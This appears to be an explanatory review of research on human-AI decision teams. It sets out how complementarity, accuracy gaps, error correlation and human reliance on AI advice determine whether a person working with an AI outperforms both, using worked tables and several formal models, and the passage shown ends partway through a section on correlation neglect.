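# Matching human and AI accuracy in studies of human-AI teams

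## What it means for human and AI accuracy to match

Research on human-AI teams studies people who do a task with an AI's help, such as a doctor who reads a scan with a diagnostic program or a paid participant who sorts product reviews while a classifier suggests labels. A main question is whether the person and the AI together can do better than either does alone. Experiments have rarely found this, as *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) points out. Researchers hoping to find it often start by choosing a task, a set of test items or an AI so that the person and the AI score about the same when working alone. They reason that two parties of similar ability can help each other more than an expert and a novice can.

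### The usual experiment

The standard experiment has three conditions. In the first, people work through a set of items unaided, for example fifty reviews to label as positive or negative. In the second, the AI labels the same fifty, and the researchers count its right answers. In the third, people see each review with the AI's label, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation, and give a final answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) calls this third arrangement "AI-assisted decision-making". The human had the final say in over 95% of the systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments). So "team" in this literature mostly means a person who receives advice from an AI and is free to ignore it.

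Some researchers put the unaided and advised participants in separate groups. Others have each person answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Many participants also have little chance to learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies in that meta-analysis, found that most of them left out design features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right.

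Standalone accuracy is the share of items that the person or the AI gets right without the other. The accuracy gap is the difference between the person's standalone accuracy and the AI's. The better-party baseline is the standalone accuracy of whichever party does better on average. It counts that party's answers to all items, including those that only the other party got right.

H is the human's standalone accuracy, A is the AI's, and T is the team's. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy or complementary team performance, means that T is greater than both H and A. Augmentation means only that T is greater than H. Hemmer and colleagues state the condition for complementarity in terms of error, requiring the team's average error to be strictly smaller than either individual error. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) splits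 the condition into two inequalities, one comparing the team with the human and the other comparing it with the AI. The first is augmentation. Every complementary team is therefore augmented, but many augmented teams are not complementary because they are no more accurate than the AI alone.

Two invented teams show the difference. All scores are percentages of items right.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Accuracy gap | Team | Team minus human | Team minus better party |
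|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level team | 70 | 72 | 2 | 76 | +6 | +4 |
| Lopsided team | 55 | 85 | 30 | 78 | +23 | −7 |

The level team is complementary because it scores 76, higher than the 70 and 72 that the human and the AI score alone. The lopsided team is augmented, since the AI's advice raises people's scores from 55 to 78, but it is not complementary, because the AI alone would have scored 85.

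The seven lost points come from underreliance, which means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. A person who accepted every answer from the AI would score exactly 85. To score 78, people must have overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, by seven items in every hundred. Overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, lowers accuracy in other cases. In the level team, accepting every answer would produce a score of 72 and eliminate the joint gain. If the human were more accurate than the AI, say 80 against 70, accepting every answer would put the team ten points below what the person could score alone.

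(Usage differs a little here. Campagner and colleagues also have a category of "beneficial over-reliance", where a person who would have been wrong accepts a right answer. For counting errors the narrower meaning is more useful.)

### Which baseline to use

If accuracy is all that counts, nobody should use the lopsided team, because the AI alone would get seven more items in every hundred right. Steyvers and Kumar raise the same difficulty for studies in which the AI is more accurate than unaided people. Participants in these studies can improve just by following the AI every time, which raises the question of why they should be involved at all, unless ethical or legal considerations call for it. By the same reasoning, a person who is more accurate alone than with the AI should work without it.

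The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. The lopsided team is almost four times as successful as the level one when judged by augmentation (+23 against +6), but it fails when judged against the better party. Readers can notice this only if the researchers scored the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues remark that studies in which teams outperform individual people often fail to check whether the teams also outperform the AI. The omission persists in research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used an automated pipeline to collect 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone.

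Augmentation may still be the right measure in some settings. Vaccaro and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, name settings where full automation cannot happen for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and settings where the AI does not align with human values. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, the AI's solo score describes an option that nobody may choose, and the practical question is whether the judge decides better with the AI's advice than without it. An ethical argument against full automation is that somebody should be answerable for the decision. For safety, a hospital might refuse to let a program act unchecked despite an excellent record, since future cases may differ from past ones.

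The 2024 paper also considers rare errors that do great harm, with radiology and bail as its examples. An AI may be more accurate on average and still miss the few cases in which a miss is disastrous. A person who catches those cases could be worth keeping despite making several routine mistakes. The paper suggests composite scores that weight errors by the harm they do, and it also calls augmentation appropriate for such high-stakes settings. The first suggestion seems stronger. The rare-error argument undermines plain accuracy as a measure, but once researchers have weighted the errors, they can score the AI alone on the same scale. Comparing the team with the better of the human and the AI then makes sense again, unless a rule forbids using the AI by itself.

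### The size of the gap and its sign

Two claims about the accuracy gap need testing, and they are easy to mistake for one another.

A small accuracy gap between human and AI favours complementarity. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) relied on this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* when they matched their AI's accuracy to the average participant's to leave more room for a joint gain. Steyvers and Kumar describe a related finding about predictions combined by a formula rather than a person. A human paired with an AI can outperform a pair of humans or a pair of AIs as long as the difference in accuracy stays below a threshold, which depends on how closely the human's and the AI's predictions are correlated.

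The other claim is that the sign of the accuracy gap matters, with teams gaining when the human is more accurate and losing when the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues reported this pattern, on average, in 2024.

The size claim is symmetrical. A human lead of ten points and an AI lead of ten points should be equally good or bad for the team. The sign claim treats those two cases as opposites, and, read literally, it puts an AI lead of one point in the same class as an AI lead of forty. Four cases show where they part:

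| Who is ahead when working alone | Prediction from size | Prediction from sign |
|---|---|---|
| Human, by 2 points | Gain more likely | Gain |
| AI, by 2 points | Gain more likely | Loss |
| Human, by 30 points | Gain less likely | Gain |
| AI, by 30 points | Gain less likely | Loss |

The size claim and the sign claim make the same predictions when the human is slightly ahead and when the AI is far ahead, so no amount of evidence from those cases can separate them. The lopsided team above, where the AI leads by 30 points and the team falls short, fits both claims. The level team is more informative. Its AI leads by two points and the team still gains, which agrees with the size claim and goes against a literal reading of the sign claim, though one such team would not refute an average across many experiments. The most informative case would be a human far ahead of the AI, because the size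 claim predicts that such a team will fall short, while the sign claim predicts that it will gain.

Both could be true to a degree. Gains might shrink as the gap widens in either direction, and shrink faster when the AI is ahead. When the gap is close to zero, it is also hard to tell which is more accurate. On a fifty-item test, a gap of two percentage points is a single item, so a different batch of items or participants could easily change who is ahead. The sign claim is therefore least reliable as a guide for studies that try to make the human and the AI equally accurate.

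Claims about the size of the accuracy gap are easily confused with claims about its sign. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm inhibits complementarity because people stop correcting its errors. This description combines size and sign, and it leaves open whether a strong human advantage would do similar harm. Their formal definitions use only the sign, so human advantage means H is greater than A by any amount, and algorithmic advantage means A is greater than H by any amount.

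Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 update that AI helped people more when the AI was the stronger party. This finding concerns augmentation, because it compares the team with the human alone. It doesn't contradict the sign claim, which uses a different baseline. Both hold for the lopsided team, whose people gain 23 points from an AI that would have done better without them.

### Matched on which items, and with whom

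"The human and the AI are equally accurate" can mean at least three things, depending on which items and which humans the speaker has in mind.

Matching accuracy can mean that people and the AI score equally on the items in the study. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a task, a dataset and an interaction protocol (the rules for who sees what and who decides). A match in accuracy is also specific to its dataset. For example, Bansal and colleagues picked fifty beer reviews on which their AI scored 84%, but on reviews in general the same AI could be much more accurate than people, or less accurate. Applying the result to a real job therefore requires comparing the job's items with the selected ones.

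A match can also mean that the AI's score is close to the mean score of the unaided participants. This is the easiest kind of match to report, but it can mislead. In the earlier example of the level team, the humans average 70 unaided, the AI scores 72 and the team averages 76. Suppose half the participants score 60 unaided and the other half 80. With the AI's advice, the weaker half always copy the AI and score 72, while the stronger half ignore it and stay at 80. The team average of 76 then beats both baselines, even though no participant scores higher than the better of their own unaided score and the AI's.

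*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of complementarity. Population-level complementarity compares the team's average score with the higher of the human average and the AI's. Individual-level complementarity compares each person's advised score with the higher of their own unaided score and the AI's. Researchers cannot compute the individual version directly if each person faces a given problem in only one condition, but the paper derives a minimum for the share of people who gain. It first replaces each unadvised person's score with the AI's wherever the AI's is higher. If 80% of these adjusted scores are at or below some level, but only 40% of advised scores are, then at least 40% of people must have scored higher with advice than either they or the AI would have alone. The paper's minimum is the largest such difference across all levels.

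Its experiment had 69 participants play a stock-ordering game, scored by profit rather than accuracy. Every player saw the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula, so "alone" meant only without a language model. Averaged over three versions of the game, the team beat the better of the human-alone and AI-alone averages by about 10%. The average individual effect was clearly positive in only one version. Even so, the estimated minimum share of people who truly gained was 30%, 36% and 60% in the three versions, so the sorting of weak and strong players can't fully explain the team's advantage. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from 12% to 58%.

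Finally, a match can mean that one particular person and the AI are equally accurate. This is the sense that matters to a radiologist deciding how far to trust a program, and equal averages don't guarantee it. The unaided participants who judged the beer reviews averaged 82% and the AI scored 84%, but the participants' scores had a standard deviation of nine points. If those scores followed a bell curve, only about one participant in six was within two points of the AI. Some of that spread is luck, because the test had only fifty items, but probably not all of it. A study with matched averages can therefore include many people who are much less accurate than the AI and many who are much more accurate, and the sign claim would predict opposite results for these two groups.

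## How an accuracy gap limits the possible gain

Much of the case for small accuracy gaps follows from counting items and needs no experiment. Counting also gives a reason why it might matter whether the person or the AI is more accurate, but that reason depends on how the person makes the final decision. The simplest setting is one person, one AI and a fixed set of items that each has answered alone.

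### Sorting the items

Each item falls into one of four groups: both the human and the AI get it right, only the human does, only the AI does, or neither does. Let r, b, c and n be the shares of items in these groups, in that order. The human's standalone accuracy is then H = r + b, and the AI's is A = r + c. Since r adds equally to both, the size of the accuracy gap is g = |b − c|.

The disagreement rate, D, is the share of items on which exactly one party is right, or b + c. If an item has two possible answers, this happens whenever the human and the AI answer differently. If there are more options, they can also give different wrong answers, and those items belong with the ones that neither gets right.

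In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) use the term "oracle" for a chooser that always sides with whichever party is right. An oracle would score r + b + c. The better party alone scores r plus the larger of b and c, so the oracle's advantage is the smaller of b and c. This advantage is the headroom, the most that a team could gain over the better-party baseline by choosing between the two answers. It comes entirely from the items that only the weaker party gets right.

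D is the sum of b and c, and g is the difference between them. Subtracting g from D therefore leaves twice the smaller one:

headroom = (D − g) / 2

For a fixed disagreement rate, headroom is largest when the gap is zero, and every two points of gap remove one point of headroom.

Hemmer and colleagues give an example with 25 items. The AI is wrong on 13, the human on 15, and both on 5. Only the human is right on 8 items, only the AI on 10, and both on 2. The disagreement rate is therefore 18 items in 25, the accuracy gap is 2 items, and the headroom is 8 items. In real data, Shi and colleagues found headroom of 12.7 percentage points for a nearly matched pair. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found 8.9 points where the AI was much more accurate.

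### How often the team must pick the right answer

Headroom is a ceiling. Working out what a team will actually score takes two assumptions: that it keeps every answer on which the human and the AI agree, and that it otherwise picks one of their two answers. Its score then depends on its discernment, q, which is the share of items with exactly one party right on which the team ends up with the right answer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the resulting identity in one of their proofs:

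T = r + qD

The better party scores r + (D + g)/2, because the larger of b and c is half of D + g. The team beats that score only if

q > 1/2 + g/(2D)

The right-hand side is the required discernment. It is 50% when the two parties are equally accurate and rises with the accuracy gap, reaching 100% when the weaker party is never right where the better one is wrong. The team's gain over the better party is D multiplied by the difference between its actual and required discernment. If the difference is negative, the product is a loss.

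A team that flips a coin whenever the two answers differ has a discernment of 50%, and it scores the average of H and A. That is 15 points below the better party when the gap is 30 points, and equal to both when there is no gap. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes the same situation in terms of payoffs: if the human's answer and the AI's have equal expected payoffs, any rate of reliance on the AI performs about equally well. When the accuracies match, a person can therefore pick badly on some items without falling behind, provided they pick well slightly more often.

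A team that always sides with the party that has the better record shows just enough discernment to match that party's accuracy, so it gains nothing. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that such a policy cannot produce complementary performance, but that using details of the individual case can. For instance, a radiologist might overrule a program on scans blurred by a patient's movement. The team needs a clue like this about the individual case, and the clue must be more reliable when the accuracy gap is large.

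How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the AI is right on two thirds of items and people follow it on two thirds of items. They score 100% if they follow it whenever it is right and correct it whenever it is wrong, but only 33.3% if every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

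Discernment can be calculated only after the decisions are made, because it depends on knowing who was right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out more generally that nobody can measure complementarity directly while decisions are being made.

### Three pairs compared

The table shows three invented pairs. In the first two, the human's and the AI's errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to fail on an item whether or not the human does. The share of items that only the human gets right is then H × (1 − A), and the share that only the AI gets right is A × (1 − H). The last column is based on an assumed discernment of 75% for every team.

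| | Both right | Only human right (b) | Only AI right (c) | Neither right | D | Gap | Headroom | Required discernment | Team minus better party at 75% discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 70%, independent errors | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% | 42% | 0 | 21 points | above 50% | +10.5 |
| Human 50%, AI 90%, independent errors | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 40 | 5 points | above 90% | −7.5 |
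| Both at 70%, nearly the same errors | 68% | 2% | 2% | 28% | 4% | 0 | 2 points | above 50% | +1 |

The unequal pair has the highest disagreement rate of the three but only 5 points of headroom, because the AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements. People who pick the correct answer in three out of four disagreements would do well in the first pair, but in the unequal pair they would do worse than the AI working alone.

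The third pair is as well matched as the first but has almost nothing to gain. The human and the AI fail on nearly the same items, so they can rarely correct each other. Matched accuracy is therefore not sufficient for a worthwhile gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that, in forecasting, predictive accuracy alone does not guarantee complementarity, which also depends significantly on the correlation between human and model errors.

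Error correlation is the tendency of the human and the AI to be wrong on the same items. Shi and colleagues measure it by taking the share of items that both get wrong and subtracting the share expected if errors were independent. In the third pair, that is 28% minus 9%, or 19%. Subtracting this excess from b and c reduces each from 21% to 2%. Each percentage point of excess shared error therefore lowers headroom by one point and disagreement by two.

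When the human and AI differ in accuracy, shared errors also raise the discernment the team needs to match its better member. Suppose the human is 60% accurate and the AI 75%. If their errors are independent, only the human is right in 15% of cases (b) and only the AI in 30% (c), so the team must pick correctly in two out of three disagreements to match the AI alone. If both are wrong in 10 percentage points more cases than independence predicts, b falls to 5% and c to 20%. The accuracy gap is still 15 points, but the required discernment rises from 67% to 80%. In a matched pair, the requirement stays at 50% however much the errors overlap, though more overlap leaves less to gain.

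The headroom formula compares pairs with the same disagreement rate, but changing either party's accuracy usually changes that rate too. Two parties with matched accuracies of 95% and independent errors have less than 5 points of headroom, about a third as much as the independent 60% and 75% pair. For this reason, Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and they dropped one candidate on which their screening model scored 95.8%. Matching accuracy therefore makes the most difference when both parties make many errors.

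(Averages cause trouble here as well. Suppose that half the participants score 60% alone, half score 80%, the AI scores 70%, and all errors are independent. Pooling everyone gives a matched pair with 21 points of headroom. Calculated separately, the weaker participants have 18 points of headroom over the AI and the stronger ones have 14 points over themselves, an average of 16. The other 5 points in the pooled figure come from comparing the stronger participants with a baseline they already beat.)

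### Who is ahead when the human decides last

So far, it makes no difference whether the human or the AI is more accurate. If a human at 80% and an AI at 70% swap scores, b and c also swap, but the headroom and the required discernment stay the same. Which one is more accurate matters only under a further assumption about how the team decides. In the usual experiment the person makes the final decision, and a natural starting point is a person who never changes an answer.

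A person who never switches to the AI's answer is right on every item that only the human gets right and wrong on every item that only the AI gets right, so their discernment is b/D. If the human is more accurate, b is the larger share, so the required discernment is also b/D. Without any switches, the team matches the better-party baseline, and it gains if switches fix more errors than they introduce. If the AI is more accurate, the required discernment is c/D, and a person who never switches falls short of it by g/D. The team then gains only if good switches outnumber bad ones by more than the accuracy gap.

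Campagner and colleagues prove both conditions for teams that keep any answer the human and the AI agree on. If the human is more accurate, the team is complementary exactly when its switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate, the team is complementary exactly when the same is true of the answers people keep against the AI's advice.

If the human is 80% accurate, the AI is 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, only the human is right on 24% of items and only the AI on 14%. If people accept half of the advice that would correct them and a quarter of the advice that would mislead them, they gain 7 points and lose 6, so the team scores 81%, one point above the human alone. If the two accuracies are swapped and people accept advice at the same rates, they gain 12 points and lose 3.5. The team then scores 78.5%, which is above the human's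 70% but below the AI's 80%, so it is augmented but not complementary.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper on reliance, measures the two habits in this example separately. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong, here 75%. Relative AI-reliance is how often they give up a wrong answer when the advice is right, here 50%. Discernment is the average of the two, weighted by b and c. People who are better at keeping right answers than at giving up wrong ones therefore have higher discernment when they are more accurate than the AI, because they start with the right answer in more of the disagreements.

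Two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show how much initial accuracy can matter. In both, part of the same endoscopy project, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI and then gave a final answer. They rated the activity of ulcerative colitis in one study and looked for possible bleeding in the other. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts, pooled over all participants.

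| | Ulcerative colitis | Possible bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers right | 82.6% | 73.0% |
| AI right | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Final answers right | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Discernment if nobody had switched | 55% | 32% |
| Required discernment | 55% | 68% |
| Actual discernment | 58% | 52% |

In the bleeding study, good switches outnumbered bad ones by 376 to 75, and discernment was 20 points higher than it would have been without switching. The team still finished more than five points below the AI. In the colitis study, good switches outnumbered bad ones by 174 to 141, and discernment rose by 3 points, which was enough for the team to beat the AI. The tasks differ in other ways besides whether people or the AI were more accurate, so the comparison illustrates how the switches add up but cannot show what caused either result.

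These results are arithmetic, not findings about how people behave. The advantage of a human lead depends on people treating their own answer as the default. If they instead copied the AI unless they had a reason not to, a team whose AI is more accurate would start level with its baseline, and a team whose human is more accurate would start g/D short of its baseline.

A human lead doesn't make a gain likely, either. Swapping the scores in the second invented pair puts the human at 90% and the AI at 50%. The AI's advice could then correct the human on only 5% of items and could mislead them on 45%. For the team to beat 90%, the person must accept useful advice at more than nine times the rate at which they accept misleading advice. Someone who rarely switches will stay close to 90%, so they risk a smaller loss than someone who rarely switches when paired with a much better AI, but the team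 can gain at most 5 points.

### When the team does more than choose

Real teams do not always keep the answers on which the human and the AI agree. In each of the seven clinical studies, people changed at least one such answer after seeing the AI's advice. This sometimes corrects an answer that both had wrong and sometimes spoils one that was right. In the colitis study, it corrected 52 answers and spoiled 15. That net gain of 37 is slightly more than half of the team's total gain of 70 answers over the clinicians alone, so the calculation from disagreements misses much of the gain in that study. Campagner and colleagues also give a general condition that does not assume teams keep agreed answers. It counts the net benefit from changing those answers, which may be negative, towards both the team's margin over the human and its margin over the AI, and it requires both margins to be positive.

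Discussion can also lead to an answer that neither party had proposed. Hemmer and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects cancer and an AI that finds none. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan influenced the AI's output, or the AI receives the patient's history, they might reach the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. Hemmer and colleagues call this collaborative potential, and they call the potential gain from choosing well between existing answers inherent potential. Guo and colleagues exclude from their results any dialogue that generates new answers. When a team can generate new answers, headroom as defined here no longer limits its gain. In the 25-item example, a team that only chooses between existing answers can correct at most 8 of the AI's 13 errors, while a team that works out new answers could in principle correct all 13.

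## Formal models of how large the gap may be

Counting items shows how often a team must pick the right answer, but not how often it will. That depends on how well each party can judge the reliability of its own answer, and on how much of that information reaches the decision-maker. Four mathematical models describe this process, and each gives a condition on how far apart the two parties can be in accuracy.

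### Pairs who share their confidence

The earliest model concerns two people rather than a person and an AI. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of participants saw two displays in quick succession, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant privately chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, the pair talked until they agreed on an answer. Both then learned which display was right.

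The researchers plotted how often each person chose the second display against the difference in contrast between the displays. The curve is steeper for people who see the target better, and its slope, s, is the person's sensitivity.

The model assumes that each person forms an impression of the contrast difference that is right on average but includes random noise. Less noise means higher sensitivity. Confidence is the impression divided by the person's typical noise, and it is positive if the impression favours the second display and negative if it favours the first. When two people disagree, they follow whoever is more confident, which is the same as adding their signed confidences and going by the sign of the total.

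For a given contrast difference, each person's confidence has an average proportional to their sensitivity and a standard deviation of 1. The total therefore has an average proportional to s₁ + s₂ and, if the two people's noise is independent, a standard deviation of √2. Dividing one by the other gives the pair's sensitivity:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

If person 1 is more sensitive than person 2, the pair beats person 1 only when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 > s₁, which is equivalent to s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1. The weaker member must therefore have more than about 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

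This allows quite a large accuracy gap. At a contrast where the stronger member is right 90% of the time, the weaker one needs to be right just over 70% of the time. At a fainter contrast, where the stronger member is right 70% of the time, the weaker one needs about 59%. If both are right 80% of the time, sharing confidence should raise the pair's accuracy to 88%, which corresponds to a discernment of 76%.

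Sharing confidence can hurt an unequal pair because equal confidence doesn't deserve equal weight. The best weight for an impression is the person's confidence multiplied by their sensitivity, and a pair who exchange only confidence leave out the multiplier. Bahrami and colleagues compared this rule with three others:

| What the pair share | Predicted pair sensitivity | Sensitivities 1 and 1 | Sensitivities 1 and 0.3 |
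|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Choices, plus feedback that reveals who is usually right | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| The impressions themselves and how noisy they are | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

In the first experiment, the weaker member of each of the 15 pairs had more than half the stronger member's sensitivity, and on average the pairs clearly beat their better members. The second experiment made some pairs unequal by secretly adding visual noise to one person's display. Its 11 pairs beat their better members when both people had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had extra noise. In most cases where the ratio of the weaker member's sensitivity to the stronger's was below 0.4, the pair did worse than its better member. A straight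 line fitted to all the conditions reaches break-even at a ratio of about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41.

Two further experiments tested talk and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs who could exchange only their choices did not outperform their better members, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer did outperform their better members. Knowing who was usually right did not make up for not knowing how sure each person was on a given trial. A person who sees an AI's label without a confidence score is in much the same position as the pairs who could exchange only choices.

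Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, repeated the test with pairs of people who could not speak but moved linked handles and felt each other's force. Pairs with a ratio above 0.4 did better than their better member, while pairs with a lower ratio did worse than theirs. Only four or five pairs had a ratio below 0.4, and the exact number is unclear from the published statistics.

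The model depends on confidence being informative. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) cites experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept following the more confident member when confidence was misleading, and did worse together than alone. According to *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, the model predicts how sensitive a pair will be but not how confident they will be in their joint answer.

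### Combining predictions with a formula

A computer can combine a person's answer with a machine's without giving either one the other's answer. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied this arrangement for image classification. As in the finding Steyvers and Kumar describe, a human-machine pair must beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, rather than the better single party.

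The model's inputs are the person's label, the person's confidence (low, medium or high) and the machine's probability for every possible label. In the model, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every label, and the true label's score is higher on average. Random variation in these scores produces errors. Once fitted to images with known labels, the model gives the most probable label for each new image.

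The model represents error correlation as ρ, the correlation between the human's and the machine's scores for the same label, given the true label. If ρ is high, an image that misleads the person towards "bear" tends to mislead the machine the same way. Although ρ measures correlation between scores rather than between right and wrong answers, it directly affects how often both are wrong. If the human and the machine each get 80% of two-option items right, both fail on 4% of items when ρ is zero and on about 9% when ρ is 0.5, which reduces headroom from 16 points to about 11.

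Let h and m be the strengths of the human and the machine, meaning how far the true label's average score stands above the others, in standard deviations. The strength of a pair, R, determines its accuracy:

- human and machine: R² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)
- two humans: R² = 2h² / (1 + ρ between humans)
- two machines: R² = 2m² / (1 + ρ between machines)

When h and m are equal, the first expression simplifies to 2h²/(1 + ρ). A matched human and machine therefore beat both alternatives only if they are less correlated with each other than either two humans or two machines are.

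When h and m differ, the bound depends on all three correlations. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between machines, which are close to their estimates. With these values, a machine weaker than the human needs at least 79% of the human's strength, and a human weaker than the machine needs at least 72% of the machine's. For example, with 16 possible labels, someone who is 80% accurate needs a machine that is at least about 64% accurate. If the human and the machine were uncorrelated, a machine that is about 36% accurate would be enough.

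The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four noise levels to make 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, with at least six for each image, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same set. To vary the networks' accuracy, they trained each one on distorted images to four different degrees. Across 320 comparisons, human-machine pairs performed best only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences. AlexNet, a network with low accuracy, was not always a better partner for a human than a second human was. Within the band, though, a less accurate machine could still help a human more than another human would, and a less accurate human could help a machine more than another machine would.

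Adding human confidence, machine confidence and a correction for errors typical of each label also raised the combined accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3% at the lowest noise level and from 63.6% to 74.8% at the highest.

The band is narrow in large part because of the baseline. It shows when a machine is a better second opinion than another human, which is a harder test than complementarity in the usual sense. Subtracting h² from the human-machine expression leaves (m − ρh)²/(1 − ρ²), which is never negative, and the same holds for m² with h and m exchanged. In theory, the combined prediction is therefore at least as accurate as the better single party at any accuracy gap, and strictly more accurate unless the weaker party's strength is exactly ρ times the stronger's.

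A person taking advice cannot get some of that theoretical gain. When m is below ρh, the formula gives the machine's score a negative weight, so a weak machine's leaning towards "bear" counts as evidence against "bear". Few people would use advice that way. The negative weight improves accuracy because the machine's score reveals part of the noise in the human's score. For the same reason, Steyvers and colleagues find that a higher correlation can help when the human and the machine differ greatly in accuracy.

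### Reliance that varies from case to case

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into kinds, such as clear and blurred scans. For each kind, the human has an average loss h, the algorithm has an average loss a, and the human's judgement gets a weight w between 0 and 1. Loss can be an error rate or the size of a mistake. The combined loss for that kind is wh + (1 − w)a. The model does not assume that anyone combines the answers well.

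Suppose w is the same for every kind, and let H and A now stand for the overall average losses. The combined average loss is then wH + (1 − w)A, which lies between H and A and so cannot be lower than the smaller one. A team that settles disagreements by flipping a coin has w = 1/2.

If w varies, the combined loss (for an algorithm that is better on average) becomes

A + (H − A) × (average w) − Cov(w, a − h)

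The middle term is the loss from giving weight to the weaker party. The covariance is positive when the human gets more weight in the kinds of case where the algorithm does relatively badly. The team beats the algorithm only if the covariance exceeds the loss. When the human and the algorithm are equally accurate, the loss is zero, so any positive covariance is enough.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with three invented scenarios in which a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The patients are of two equally common kinds. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for one kind of patient and the second is for the other.

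| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Cost | Covariance | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly placed reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.160 | 0.785 |
| Well-placed reliance | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.525 |
| Well-placed reliance, more varied losses | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.450 |

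The average gap is 0.25 grades in every scenario, but only the last team beats the algorithm. Its doctor relies on the algorithm in the same way as in the row above, so the improvement comes from the larger contrast between the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths. This team would do at least as well as the algorithm with a gap of up to 0.35 grades, compared with 0.20 in the middle scenario.

Variation does not help if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It can still help when both parties find the same cases hard. In another example, the doctor's losses on two kinds of patient are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first kind, but the combined loss is again 0.45 because the doctor is much better than the algorithm on the second.

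(There is a cost for some patients. In the last scenario in the table, the doctor alone is off by 0.35 grades on the second kind of patient, and the team is off by 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that a complementary team in their model can never improve on the human for every kind of case.)

The result about fixed weights applies to averaging losses, not predictions. If the true grade is 3, and the doctor predicts 2 and the algorithm predicts 4, the average of their predictions is exactly right. The model assumes that the team's loss on each kind of case lies between the two parties' losses, which excludes this result. This assumption also requires the kinds to be narrow enough to capture whatever clue the team uses. In the contrast experiment, two equally sensitive people have the same error rate at every contrast level but still gain from working together, because their confidence varies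 from one trial to the next. Donahue and colleagues did not test their model on data.

### Advice that repeats what the person already knows

When a doctor and a program read the same X-ray and agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook this. In the model, a person estimates a quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each see some of a common pool of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

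The model measures information as precision, the inverse of the variance of an estimate's error. Background knowledge has precision τ₀, the person's clues τ_H and the AI's τ_A. Someone who understood the overlap would discount the repeated clues, and advice could then never make their expected loss worse. Amin and colleagues instead assume correlation neglect, in which the person knows how precise each source is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. With T standing for τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected losses are:

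- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

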